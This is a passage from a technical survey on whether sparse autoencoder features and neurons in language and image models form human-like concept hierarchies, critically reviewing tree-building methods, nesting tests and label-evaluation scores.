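
1. Turn each feature's text description into an embedding and reduce its number of dimensions.
2. Link two features if each is among the other's nearest neighbours.
3. Put all features in one group. Pick a few that are far apart as seeds and assign every other feature to the nearest seed, preferring assignments that keep each new group connected by links.
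4. If a new group is too spread out or poorly connected, choose new seeds and try again.
5. Ask a summarizer to name the parent, then split each of the new groups in the same way.

This method is divisive, and it places a child under a parent because their descriptions are similar. Activations affect which features survive the filter but not where they go in the tree, so the tree has the circularity described earlier for text-based distances. Winnicki and colleagues give an example of a misleading description. A tree built from descriptions would put their "yellow" feature with the colours, but that feature was often active together with one for national parks, mostly in sentences about Yellowstone.

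Another problem is that the parents' labels are broad because the researchers asked for broad labels. The summarizer is given typical children, children from the edges of the group, features just outside it, and a few individual features from lower down. Including outside features is sensible, because a name that also fits them is too broad. But the summarizer is also told to name a concept that covers all the children and is more general than any one of them. Given an arbitrary union of "photosynthesis" and "blood pressure", a summarizer with the same instructions could answer "biological processes", which is broader than either but is not evidence that the two belong together.

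None of the published measurements addresses this. Winnicki and colleagues also connected features that were active in the same sentences, and found that connections between features from the same chapter made up 87% of the total connection strength. That score describes a graph of activations, not the tree or its labels. It also partly results from the filter, which favoured features concentrated in particular parts of the book. The obvious control would be the blinded prediction test described earlier, with arbitrary groups given to the same summarizer under the same instructions.

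### A forest of SAEs

Luo and colleagues make the hierarchy part of the training. They train four SAEs together on activations from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each feature can have one parent in the next smaller SAE. The program minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\Big(\lVert \hat x_\ell-x\rVert^2+\lambda_\ell\, n_\ell(x)\Big)+\rho\sum_{p}\Big\lVert f_p(x)-\sum_{c\in C(p)} f_c(x)\Big\rVert^2$$

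where $\hat x_\ell$ is the reconstruction by SAE number $\ell$ and $n_\ell(x)$ is the number of its features that are active. The second part compares each parent's contribution to the reconstruction, $f_p(x)$, with the sum of the contributions of its children, $C(p)$. Its weight $\rho$ is 0.01. In other words, training rewards children for adding up to their parent. To strengthen the link, the program also replaces a random 5% of the parents' contributions with those of their children when it computes the reconstruction.

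Every 5,000 steps, each feature gets the parent whose encoder vector is most similar to its own. The encoder vector holds the weights that determine how active a feature is. The 20% of features with the poorest matches get no parent, so the result is a forest of separate trees.

One of the published trees is relevant to the weekday question. Its root is a feature for time in general, with children for daily and longer timescales. The daily feature has children for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day such as mornings. The parent features match concepts a person would recognise, but Luo and colleagues warn that the labels simplify what the features respond to and that a child can be active when its parent isn't.

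To measure this, they calculated how often a parent is active when its child is, and the reverse. They also predicted that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was, and counted the mismatches. As a control, they trained four SAEs separately and assigned parents afterwards by the same rule. In each cell below, the first figure is for the forest and the second for this control.

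| Model and layer | Parent active, given child | Child active, given parent | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-2B, layer 6** | 0.752 / 0.651 | 0.403 / 0.331 | 23.2 / 34.6 |
| **Gemma-2-2B, layer 13** | 0.769 / 0.662 | 0.432 / 0.343 | 21.3 / 36.1 |
| **Gemma-2-2B, layer 20** | 0.800 / 0.729 | 0.461 / 0.395 | 19.4 / 30.6 |
| **Qwen3-4B, layer 18** | 0.347 / 0.309 | 0.197 / 0.179 | 28.7 / 46.4 |

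The figures for Gemma are well above chance. With 50 of 2,048 features active on a typical token, an average parent in the smallest SAE is active on only 2.4% of tokens. But the control shows most of the same increase over chance, and in Qwen3-4B the children are active without their parents about two thirds of the time. One would expect fewer mismatches after training children to sum to their parents. When Luo and colleagues removed that part of the objective, the mismatches at layer 13 rose from 21.3 to 29.7.

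The control shows that training the SAEs together helps. It doesn't test whether the parents are meaningful, because both forests link similar features and so provide no arbitrary groups of features for comparison.

To evaluate meaning, Luo and colleagues gave a language model, Qwen3-Max, text that activated the two features in each of 5,000 randomly chosen parent-child pairs, and asked whether one feature's concept was a narrower version of the other's. The share of yes answers was higher for the forest than for the control. However, the prompt didn't specify which feature should be the broader one, so a pair in the wrong order would also have passed. The model also judged each pair separately, so a parent could pass with each of its children even if no single label fitted the whole family. Another reason for caution is that the language-model judge Zhang and colleagues used approved good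 and bad groupings about equally often.

Luo and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that inputs for sibling features lay closer to each other than to inputs for a feature from a distant branch. Siblings share a parent because their encoder vectors resemble the parent's, so their inputs would probably lie close together even if the parent had no recognisable meaning.

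Their comparison of tree shapes is relevant to methods that build trees by merging pairs. Limiting each parent to two children raised the mismatches from 21.3 to 22.8, and forcing every feature to have a parent raised them to 24.0. Luo and colleagues infer that concepts naturally branch in more than two directions. The difference is small, but the idea is plausible for a concept like "day of the week", which has seven children. A binary tree can only form this group through intermediate groups, some of which may have no name.

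Training the SAEs together also reduced absorption. On a standard benchmark, the largest SAE had an average absorption score of 0.078, compared with 0.156 for an SAE of the same size trained separately. In the smallest SAEs, absorption was below 0.02 with both training methods.

### A tree inside one SAE

*Tree SAE* puts the whole hierarchy into a single SAE. In the main experiments, on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, the researchers divided 24,576 features into two or four levels. A feature can have one parent at any earlier level, and a gate ensures that it is active only when that parent is:

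$$f_c^*(x)=\begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x)>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The gate switches a child off whenever its parent is inactive, so a child cannot absorb its own parent. For the same reason, the first measure in the table above would be exactly 1 for every pair in this tree, regardless of what the features represent.

The researchers argue that this kind of *activation coverage* is not enough to make one feature the parent of another. One of their features had no apparent theme and was active on about 20% of tokens. Coverage alone would make it the parent of most of the narrow features they could interpret, because those were active only on tokens where it was too. Another feature was active mainly on time words such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". Coverage correctly gave it a feature for "Monday" as a child, but also one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because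 the time feature was weakly active on those words.

Their remedy is a second condition. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate the tokens that activate the child from all other tokens. The probe's weights give a direction $d_c^*$ for the child's concept. If $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the directions that the child and parent features add to the reconstruction, the pair's score is

$$S=\min\big(d_c^*\cdot d_c,\;\; d_c^*\cdot d_p\big)$$

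The score is high only if both features help rebuild the child's concept. The time feature scores high with "Monday" and low with the political words.

This condition isn't enough by itself either. A feature for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the direction for "Monday" better than the time feature did, presumably because of the shared letters. Coverage rules it out as a parent. A strict control needs near misses like this prefix feature, which resembles the child more than the real parent does but has the wrong meaning.

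Training encourages the second condition indirectly. Instead of one reconstruction error, the program adds up an error for every level:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{l}\hat x_t-x\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat x_t$ is the contribution from level $t$. The first level therefore has to approximate the activations before the narrower features are added. Suppose the activations on "Monday" form a vector of length 1, and the parent's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with it. At its best strength, the parent alone reduces the squared error from 1 to $1-0.6^2=0.64$. A parent at right angles to "Monday" can't reduce the error, so training discourages it from being active there.

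The program assigns children to parents by reconstruction error, not by meaning. It adds up the error on all tokens where a parent is active, then moves unused features to the parents with the most error per child, counting the new child. For example, a parent with an accumulated error of 90 and two children would have 30 per child after gaining a third. A parent with an error of 40 and no children would have 40 after gaining its first, so it gets the next feature. Any relation in meaning between parent and child has to develop in later training, through the gate and the errors at each level.

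The researchers sampled 100 parents from each SAE and checked whether both parent and child were among the five features that best matched the child's probe direction. More pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in three other kinds of SAE, though the researchers acknowledge that some pairs in the trees still fail. The comparison shows that the training works as intended, but a random parent would almost never be among the best five of 24,576 features, so this is a weak test of whether parent and child are related in meaning. As with the forest, the researchers tested only one child at a time and didn't check whether a parent's label fits all of its children.

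The low co-activation of siblings, less than 3.0%, shows that they aren't duplicates, but not that they share a parent concept. In the sparsest two-level version, about 6 of the 18,432 lower features are active on any token, so a typical lower feature is active on 0.03% of tokens. If two such features were independent, each would be active on only 0.03% of the tokens that activate the other. A family of unrelated features, such as "Monday", "Republican" and "HTTP request", could therefore easily pass the 3% test.

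Sparsity also partly explains low co-activation. Luo and colleagues point out that penalizing active features discourages siblings from being active together. Siblings in their forest were active together no more often than in ordinary SAEs.

### Splitting a known concept

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, work in the opposite direction and divide concepts that people have already labelled. They first train an image network that represents each labelled concept by a vector, using labels for broad concepts only. They then train a two-level SAE on those vectors. For a vector $e$, its reconstruction is

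$$e\approx\sum_{\ell\in T}\Big(a_\ell d_\ell+\sum_{j\in S_\ell} a_{\ell j}\,d_{\ell j}\Big)$$

$T$ contains the few most active upper-level features. Each feature $\ell$ in $T$ has its own list of lower-level features, and $S_\ell$ contains the most active ones on that list. The $a$'s are the features' strengths and the $d$'s are their directions. Training minimises the squared error. As in Tree SAE, lower-level features contribute only when their parent is active. The researchers then train a new network to predict the concepts found at both levels alongside the original labels.

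They tested both levels on synthetic pictures of kitchens, where the upper features should find ingredients such as apples and the lower ones should find varieties such as red apples. They matched each expected concept to the discovered feature with the highest ROC-AUC, the probability that a picture with the concept scores higher than a picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and they counted only matches above 0.7. On new pictures, the final network predicted the matched ingredients with an average of 0.80 and the matched varieties with 0.79.

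These figures are encouraging because they use true labels that the network had not seen. They are also selective, because Hill and colleagues left out every discovered feature that matched no expected concept. The averages therefore measure how well the successful matches work, not what share of the discovered parents a person would recognise. The baselines are other networks that predict concepts, and none of them gives the children a different parent. One baseline, an earlier version of the method with only one discovered level, scored 0.80.

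The gate also makes it easier for children to look like refinements. Suppose a lower feature under "apple" simply detects red things. It counts only in pictures where the apple feature is active, so it would match "red apple" well. It would be a child of "apple" because of the gate, not because of anything it has in common with apples.

The broadest concepts come from human labels, which is a bigger limitation for the weekday question. The method can find "Monday" and "Tuesday" inside a known concept of "weekday", but it can't show that starting from the two days would lead to "weekday". The ingredients are a partial exception, since the network discovers both "apple" and its varieties. But the researchers designed the pictures to contain the hierarchy and specified in advance which discovered concepts could match which labels.

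### Measuring breadth without a summarizer

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, offer a way to check whether a parent is broader than its children without asking anyone for a broad label. They worked with SAEs trained on image data. For each feature $f$, they calculate how similar the images that activate it are to one another:

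$$s(f)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j\,\cos(e_i,e_j)}{\sum_{i,j}\tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j}$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $\tilde a_i$ is the feature's activation on it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature for tennis rackets should score higher than one for tennis, because the images that activate it have more in common. A parent-child pair passes if the parent's score is lower than the child's.

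An arbitrary union could pass this test. A parent that covers both tennis rackets and pine cones, for example, would count as broader than either child because its images are so mixed. Grandien and colleagues therefore also measure how similar siblings are by comparing the average embeddings of the images that most activate each one. They report random baselines for both measures, which correspond roughly to abstraction and coherence.

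Most of the SAEs they tested don't come with a tree, so they built one by linking features that tend to be active together. In an ordinary SAE trained on embeddings from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, about a third of the features were part of the hierarchy, and both scores were good. This is some of the better evidence that SAE features fall into broader and narrower concepts without being trained to. But most of the hierarchies were shallow. Only one kind of SAE produced a deeper one, and its features hardly became more specific below the first two levels.

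Ordinary SAEs did worse when Grandien and colleagues examined how strongly parent and child features activated. Even when both were active, the parent's activation tended to be weaker when the child's was stronger, which the researchers call "soft" absorption. The design Li and Ren had proposed to fix absorption did no better than an ordinary SAE, and often did slightly worse.

H-SAE, which imposes a tree during training and inspired the two-level SAE of Hill and colleagues, had the worst result for abstraction. Almost none of its parents were broader than their children, whereas ordering each pair at random would put the broader feature on top about half the time. Its features were also barely more coherent than random ones. Hill and colleagues trained their version on different data, so it may not have the same fault, but the result shows that a gate can produce a perfectly regular tree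 that doesn't run from broad concepts to narrow ones. Nobody seems to have applied these measures to Tree SAE, the forest or the abstraction tree.

Grandien and colleagues checked their two scores against a known hierarchy of image categories, but they caution that similarity between embeddings cannot replace human judgement. One of their trees illustrates the problem with a parent for "pool" whose children include swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. Swimming pools and billiard tables have only a word in common, but CLIP learned from captions, so it places pictures close together if the same word describes them. If the sibling score also uses CLIP's embeddings, it could rate this family as coherent.

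## Whether neuron groups follow human category trees

The trees described so far are built from a network's own units, and a person then has to name the parent groups. Researchers have also started from categories that people already use, such as those in WordNet, found the neurons or features that match each one, and checked whether the matches nest in the same way as the categories. Image researchers did this first, with neurons, and a 2026 study extended it to SAE features in a language model.

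### The neurons for "mammal"

*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) examines whether image classifiers trained only on narrow categories have neurons responsible for broader ones. The classifiers had learned the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The training labels included "Husky" and "Persian cat", but never "mammal" or "animal".

For each image, the network's gradients give an estimate of which positions in a layer matter for a category. Positions that score at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 belong to the category, and the rest are background. Each position has a list $r$ of activations, one per neuron. A linear classifier $L_e(r)$ learns to distinguish the positions of category $e$ from the background and the positions of other categories.

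The classifier's weights are a poor guide to each neuron's importance, because neurons can be useful only in combination. The researchers therefore use a *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. They pick a random set $S$ of neurons, keep their activations, replace all the others with random values, and retrain the classifier. They repeat this with neuron $d$ added to the set and record how much the classifier's confidence changes:

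$$\phi(d,e)=\frac{1}{M\,|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(L_e^{\langle S_i\cup d\rangle}(r)-L_e^{\langle S_i\rangle}(r)\Big)\right|$$

Here $R$ contains the positions of all categories and the background, and $M$ is the number of random sets. The ten highest-scoring neurons count as the neurons for that category.

In the network VGG-19, the classifier for "mammal" had an F1 of 0.04 in an early layer and about 0.8 in a late one. In the late layer, neuron 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". Other neurons mattered only for broad categories or only for narrow ones. A category therefore shares some neurons with its subcategories but doesn't include all of theirs. Lists of ten neurons per category couldn't show full inclusion anyway, because the top ten for "mammal" can't contain the top ten for both "canine" and "feline"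 unless those two lists are the same.

The sharing is also ambiguous because the formula takes an absolute value. A neuron that reliably *lowers* the classifier's confidence also scores high, so a neuron that separates mammals from birds could count as responsible for both. Neurons 199 and 445 did score high for both categories. Neuron 199 also scored high for "car", and the "bird" classifier responded to car wheels, so some of the sharing is unrelated to the category tree.

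As a check, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on only 20 neurons and used them to locate objects in other photographs. Classifiers that used the 20 highest-scoring neurons worked better than those that used 20 random ones for "bird", "animal", "person" and objects in general. This shows that the chosen neurons carry information about the category, but not that the network prefers natural categories to arbitrary ones. If the same kind of classifier were trained for "dogs or cars", its neurons would probably overlap with those for dogs and those for cars.

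### Building the union into the network

Li, Jia and Wang (2016), in *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors*, fixed the parents in advance instead of searching for them. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 superclasses of five. The second-to-last layer of their network had 100 neurons in 20 groups of five. The output for each superclass was the highest activation in its group, so a parent was active whenever one of its children was. They trained the network using only the 20 superclass labels.

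Within each group, the neurons competed. If neuron $i$ receives a total input of $z_i$, its output is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{1+\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

where the sum covers all neurons in the group. For example, if two neurons receive 3 and 1, their outputs are 0.84 and 0.11. The 1 in the denominator allows the whole group to stay quiet.

To see whether the neurons had specialised, the researchers assigned each test image to the most active neuron in the group for its superclass. They then named each neuron after the subclass it received most often. These names were correct for 43.96% of images, compared with 20% expected by chance. Without the competition, the same network scored 22.47%. The competition therefore made the neurons specialise, which taking the maximum over a group didn't do by itself.

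On a second dataset, with 66 subclasses in ten superclasses, the scores were 35.40% with competition and 9.83% without it, against a chance level of 17.33%. The 9.83% score is odd because naming each neuron after its most frequent subclass should guarantee at least 15% on this dataset. The researchers must have calculated accuracy somewhat differently from their description, but the gap between the two networks is still large.

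The result is about narrower concepts under a parent that the designers supplied, so it can't show that merging the five neurons leads to a parent the network found by itself. It does show a problem with clustering by correlation, which would tend to separate neurons in the same superclass because competing siblings are rarely active together. In the first layer of another network, where each group had two neurons, competition tended to pair a vertical-edge detector with a horizontal-edge detector.

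Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, clustered first and brought in the human categories afterwards. They linked neurons whose activations had a rank correlation above 0.3 and used the pattern of links to give each output class a vector. They then merged these vectors step by step into a tree. To name a cluster $C$, they compared it with each WordNet category $t$:

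$$F(C,t)=\frac{2\,n_{C,t}}{n_C+n_t}$$

Here $n_C$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of classes in the cluster and the category, and $n_{C,t}$ is the number in both. A cluster of six classes that contains four of the five dogs would score 0.73 for "dog". The researchers assigned each category to one cluster and deleted clusters with no assigned category. They then checked how many of the remaining parent-child links also appear in WordNet.

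Horta and colleagues judge the resulting taxonomies reasonably good for networks not trained on a hierarchy. Unsurprisingly, networks that had also learned the broader categories did better on indirect links such as "dog" under "animal". The baseline, an untrained network, is a useful lower bound, but it lacks everything the trained network learned. Shuffling the classes among the leaves of the trained network's tree would have tested the merges more directly. Deleting the clusters that match no category also hides how many merges have no name.

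### Nesting without a taxonomy

Zhang and colleagues first tested their lattice method (described in the section on merged groups) on data with no hierarchy. They made twelve overlapping clusters of points in a plane, arranged in an inner and an outer ring, and trained many SAEs on the points. For each cluster, they found the features that were active on every training point in it, then the region where all of those features were active together. If this region contained most of another cluster, the second cluster looked like a child of the first.

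The regions of inner clusters contained 92 to 95% of their neighbours farther out, compared with only 70 to 73% in the reverse direction. The labels contain no information about parents and children, so the asymmetry must come from the shape of the activating sets.

A simpler case shows how this could happen. Suppose two clusters lie on a line, one at a distance of 1 from the centre and one at 2. One feature is active beyond 0.5 and another beyond 1.5, so the inner cluster activates only the first feature, while the outer one activates both. The same pattern should appear if the outer cluster were a kind of inner cluster, as Monday is a kind of weekday, but here it appears only because the outer cluster is farther from the centre.

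These apparent parents were also easy to misname. For each cluster, the researchers found the combination of features that matched it best, then checked which cluster that combination fitted best. It was a different cluster about 80% of the time for apparent parents and less than 5% of the time for apparent children.

### Finding a human concept among Gemma's features

The main experiments use 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B, trained on the running vector after layer 12. Half are ReLU SAEs and half are Top-K SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features for each token. The SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and each size comes at six levels of sparsity. The inputs are the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space.

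Most of the human concepts are about spelling. These are useful because they nest exactly, since every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". Zhang and colleagues locate a concept by finding every feature active on at least 70% of its tokens and taking the one active on the fewest tokens overall. They call this feature the concept's *node*. A concept has no node if no feature meets the 70% threshold, or if the selected feature is active on more than half of all tokens.

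Even single letters seldom had a good match. The node contained the letter's tokens and little else in only 5% of the 936 combinations of an SAE and a letter. More often, it contained nearly all of them but was about 2.7 times too large. The node for "b", for example, also contained "getBean" and "listBox". For every letter, the node covered 25 to 90% of the tokens with that letter in second place, but only 3 to 27% of the tokens with it in neither of the first two places. The features therefore represent something like "this letter near the start", which is close to the human concept but not the same.

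A simple classifier trained on the same vectors identified the first letter with an accuracy of 0.958, so missing information doesn't explain the mismatch. Choosing the feature with the best F1 for each letter, instead of the smallest feature that covers it, also gave a good match in only 5% of cases.

### What happens to nested concepts

With letters, prefixes, word lists and a few other kinds, there are 1,628 human concepts and 1,614 pairs in which one lies inside another. Over 36 SAEs, this makes 58,104 pairs. Each pair has one of these outcomes:

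- **Nested:** at least 70% of the child node's tokens activate the parent's node, but not the reverse.
- **Merged:** both concepts have the same node, or two nodes that contain each other by the 70% rule.
- **Not nested:** neither node contains the other.
- **No parent node:** no sufficiently selective feature covers the parent.

In 0.4% of pairs, the child's node is broader than the parent's. As a control, the researchers replaced the child with a random, same-sized part of the parent.

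| Child and parent | Pairs | Nested | Merged | Not nested | No parent node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-letter prefix in letter ("st" in "s")** | 11,484 | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| **Random part of the letter** | 11,484 | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| **Three-letter prefix in two-letter prefix** | 39,636 | 0.9% | 39.4% | 32.3% | 27.0% |
| **Word list in its group (weekdays in "time")** | 396 | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
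| **Random part of the group** | 396 | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| **All real pairs** | 58,104 | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 30.1% |

The controls show that the "not nested" outcome is mostly real. A random set of tokens that start with "s" has no feature of its own, so it usually gets the same node as the letter. A real prefix is much more likely to have a smaller feature elsewhere.

The 0.8% is weaker evidence against human-like hierarchies than it looks. About 88% of the pairs are one prefix inside another or inside a letter. A pair can be nested only if the SAE has a separate, narrower feature for the child, and there is little reason for a language model to have one for each of 1,101 three-letter beginnings. Word lists, which are closer to the concepts people would look for in a tree, make up only 0.7% of the pairs.

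### Weekdays and "time"

The 396 word-list pairs come from eleven combinations of a list and a group, such as weekdays or months within "time", each repeated in all 36 SAEs. About 49 of the pairs (12.4%) are nested, a far higher rate than for the random controls or the prefixes. A single combination that nested in every SAE would produce a rate of 9.1% by itself, so it is unclear whether many lists nest occasionally or one or two nest nearly always.

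Most word lists (59.8%) have a node that lies outside their group's node. Zhang and colleagues use weekdays and "time" as their example, but the published percentages pool all eleven combinations. The words for days can still activate the feature for time. Across the different kinds of pairs, the child's tokens fell within the parent's node in 78 to 98% of cases where the parent had one, so the mismatch usually comes from the child's node.

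For example, suppose there are 40 weekday tokens, and the smallest feature that covers them is active on 36 of them and on 64 other tokens. Suppose the time feature is active on all 36 of those weekdays but on only ten of the other 64 tokens. Then 46% of the weekday feature's 100 tokens activate the time feature. This is below the 70% threshold, so the pair counts as not nested, even though every weekday that activates the weekday feature also activates the time feature.

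The prompts could also have affected the result. Before each token, Gemma read two lines of examples like "tartan has the first letter: T". In that context, representing the spelling of "Monday" is much more useful to the model than representing its meaning. The same features might nest better on ordinary sentences about the days of the week.

The study also can't test whether "Monday" merges with "Tuesday". It included only concepts with at least 30 training tokens, and a single day has only a handful of spellings, with or without a capital or a leading space. The shared day neurons that Shafran and colleagues found in GPT-2 therefore remain the closer evidence on weekdays.

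### One child with several parents

The prefix "tw" is the clearest example of why a tree can be the wrong shape. In one of the smaller Top-K SAEs, the feature for "t" is active on 10,347 training tokens and the feature for "w" on 5,138. Tokens such as "twin" have a "t" and a "w" near the start, so both features cover them. The rule places "tw" under the smaller feature, "w". Only 6% of the tokens that activate the "w" feature also activate the "t" feature, so the pair of "tw" and "t" counts as not nested.

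Prefixes often have two parents. Across all the SAEs, a prefix fell within the node of its first letter in 96% of cases and within that of its second letter in 44%. Both parents are valid, since "tw" is a case of "w near the start". A tree would have to drop one of the two links, and which one it keeps may depend on something irrelevant, such as which feature is smaller. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend SAEs structured as a lattice or another kind of graph.

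Some pairs did nest properly. In a larger Top-K SAE, "sw" had its own feature, which was active on 331 training tokens, and 72% of those tokens also activated the node for "s". But only 47% of the 331 tokens started with "sw", so even this child feature matched the human concept loosely.

### Starting from the features

The results look better when the hierarchy comes from the SAE and people then describe it. Zhang and colleagues ordered 269,580 features from the 36 SAEs by placing one feature below another if at least 70% of the tokens that activated the first also activated the second. A feature's parent is the smallest feature above it. In the hypernym test described earlier, 70% of parent-child pairs passed when the parent was active on less than 1% of tokens, but 3% passed when it was active on more than 10%.

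Most children (87%) had a parent in the broadest category. Even if all the other children had a parent in the narrowest category, only about 12% of all links would pass at these rates.

The 70% and the 0.8% aren't comparable, because the first test lets a language model write any short rule that fits a pair of features, while the second looks for a match to a human concept among existing features. The two tests also use different sets of concepts, as the researchers acknowledge. Together, the results support the claim that some of the SAE's own nesting makes sense to people, even though it rarely reproduces a hierarchy chosen in advance.

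The encoder vectors of a child and its parent, which determine when each feature is active, were nearly at right angles. The child's tokens fell within the parent's because of which tokens occur in the vocabulary, not because the two encoder vectors point in similar directions. In an ordinary SAE, a method that assigns parents by the similarity of encoder vectors, as Luo and colleagues do in their forest, would therefore miss many of these pairs.

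### Combining two features

Zhang and colleagues also tested the intersection of two features, the tokens on which both are active. They took 120 pairs that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance. For 37 of them (31%), a language model found a rule that described the shared tokens with an F1 above 0.7. The tokens that activated only one of the two features were much harder to describe, with success rates of 1 to 4%.

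Some intersections are obvious, such as the words "ancient" and "fossil", which are shared by a feature for ancient peoples and rulers and another for words meaning "outdated". Others are less predictable. One feature covers forms and translations of "add", and another covers verbs for arranging and sorting. Their intersection picks out verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete", with an F1 of 0.94. These intersections are narrower than the features they combine, so they are evidence that the "all" rule can make specific concepts, but not that merging siblings makes a broader one.

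Pairs that were often active together didn't always have a clear meaning. The language model couldn't describe a pattern in six of the 120 intersections, including one pair that was active together 18 times as often as expected by chance. Naming an intersection could also lead to the wrong feature. When the researchers collected all the tokens that fitted a rule and looked for the node of that new set, they usually got a third, much larger feature. For example, a rule about farming terms led to a feature for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

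A related experiment with photographs shows that a group of features can match a human category that was absent from the SAE's training data. When the training data included pictures of tench, a single Top-K feature identified them with an F1 of 0.98. After the researchers removed those pictures, the best combination of features still reached 0.80. A good match between a group and a category therefore doesn't prove that the SAE learned the category as such.

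### Absorption as overlap

Absorption occurs when a broad feature is inactive where a narrower one is active. Researchers usually describe it as a child taking inputs from its parent. Zhang and colleagues examined 7,067 features that absorbed tokens from a letter's main feature. None lay below the main feature in the ordering, and 99.99% were incomparable with it, meaning neither contained the other.

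That figure is less informative than it seems, because absorption itself reduces the overlap. The "Lily" feature and the female-names feature from the previous section would also count as incomparable, even though the concept of female names fully contains "Lily". The other tokens that activate the absorbing features are better evidence. About half of them don't start with the letter in question, so the absorbing features aren't narrower versions of the letter feature.

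In one SAE, for example, the main feature for "s" missed 682 test tokens that start with "s". Another feature absorbed 306 of them, including "stal" and "stasis". It was active on 4,379 tokens, of which only 56% started with "s", and the rest had "st" elsewhere, as in "RestController". The main feature therefore represents "s near the start" and the other represents "st anywhere". When a token fits both, the SAE uses the "st" feature, which is more specific.

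Such a large share is unusual. Most absorbing features are for whole words or stems, often with translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem", and each accounts for only about 1% of the tokens that the letter's feature misses. Many other misses have causes other than absorption. For example, the features for "b" and "m" miss many Indonesian verbs, mainly because Gemma represents the verbs' first letters only weakly.

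In Top-K SAEs, the missing broader feature often has a positive input that is not among the $k$ largest. With $k = 20$, its input was positive on 85 to 96% of the tokens where only a narrower feature was active, compared with 2 to 12% for a random feature. The vector may therefore still contain some trace of the broader concept even when the broader feature is inactive.

### Sparsity and thresholds

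Whether the same letters and prefixes look like a hierarchy can depend on how many features the SAE allows to be active. For the largest Top-K SAEs, the researchers compared each letter's main feature (the parent) with features for which at least half of the tokens start with that letter (the children). Precision is the share of the parent's tokens that start with the letter.

| Active features per token | Parent active, given child | Precision of the parent | Letter's tokens with only a child active |
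|---|---|---|---|
| **40** | 0.41 | 0.80 | 35% |
| **160** | 0.91 | 0.42 | 4% |
| **640** | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0% |

On average, only 16% of the tokens that activated a parent in the last SAE started with that parent's letter, and each parent was active on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters. The second column alone is therefore misleading, because it makes this SAE's hierarchy look almost perfect.

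The 70% threshold matters too. If a feature had to be active on every token of a concept, the parent would have no node in 96% of the nested pairs. But at 70%, containment no longer carries over from one level to the next. A "Monday" feature could have 70% of its tokens inside a weekday feature, and the weekday feature could have 70% of its tokens inside a time feature, even if the Monday and time features shared no tokens.

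Even at 70%, the results depend on the choice of node. When Zhang and colleagues used the intersection of all the features that cover a letter, instead of the smallest one, the result no longer contained the letter itself in 84% of cases for Top-K SAEs and 99% for ReLU SAEs. When they used the feature with the best F1 for each prefix and each letter, the two features were unrelated in 78 to 89% of cases, and the hierarchy seemed to disappear. They set the thresholds by hand and only partly tested how these affect the results. They also added several analyses after seeing the first results, including the count of second letters on which the "near the start" interpretation is based.

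## How a tree can suggest meaning that is absent

Some misleading merges come from the clustering itself. The algorithm joins groups until only one root remains, even if the groups are unrelated, and the positions of activations can produce nesting in data that has no hierarchy. Other errors come from the labels, the choice of text, or the random initialization of training. These are harder to notice because the resulting merge can have a plausible name.

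### Labels that are too broad

A language model will produce a name for most lists, but most of the rules in Zhang and colleagues' held-out test failed on new tokens. How a test scores the names determines whether it catches the bad ones.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a simple example. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron is active only on the three pets. Three common scores rate four possible labels as follows:

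| Label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that are active | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| **cat** | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| **pet** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **animal** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Researchers often show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits. This measures only the first column, where "animal" does as well as "pet". (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first column recall and the second precision. Earlier sections used the two words the other way round.)

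Researchers proposed two checks for any score of how well a label fits a neuron. Each check starts with a correct label, represented as a list of the inputs it fits. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the list, and the extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long. Both changes make the label worse, so a useful score should fall. The researchers tried 18 scores on vision and language models, and passed a score if it fell by more than 0.001 in over 90% of cases in every test. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the Jaccard index and the area under the precision-recall curve. The score in the first column never fell when they doubled the list.

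Most failures come from neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron is active on 0.1% of tokens and random tokens are added to its perfect label until it covers twice as many, half of the tokens it covers are wrong, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. But the label still covers every active token and excludes 99.9% of the others, so the average of those two rates falls only from 1 to 0.9995. Sampling can also make a good score less reliable. In the extra-labels test, correlation fell in 99.9% of cases, but in only 60% when the sample was built with a common shortcut, taking half of it from the neuron's strongest activations.

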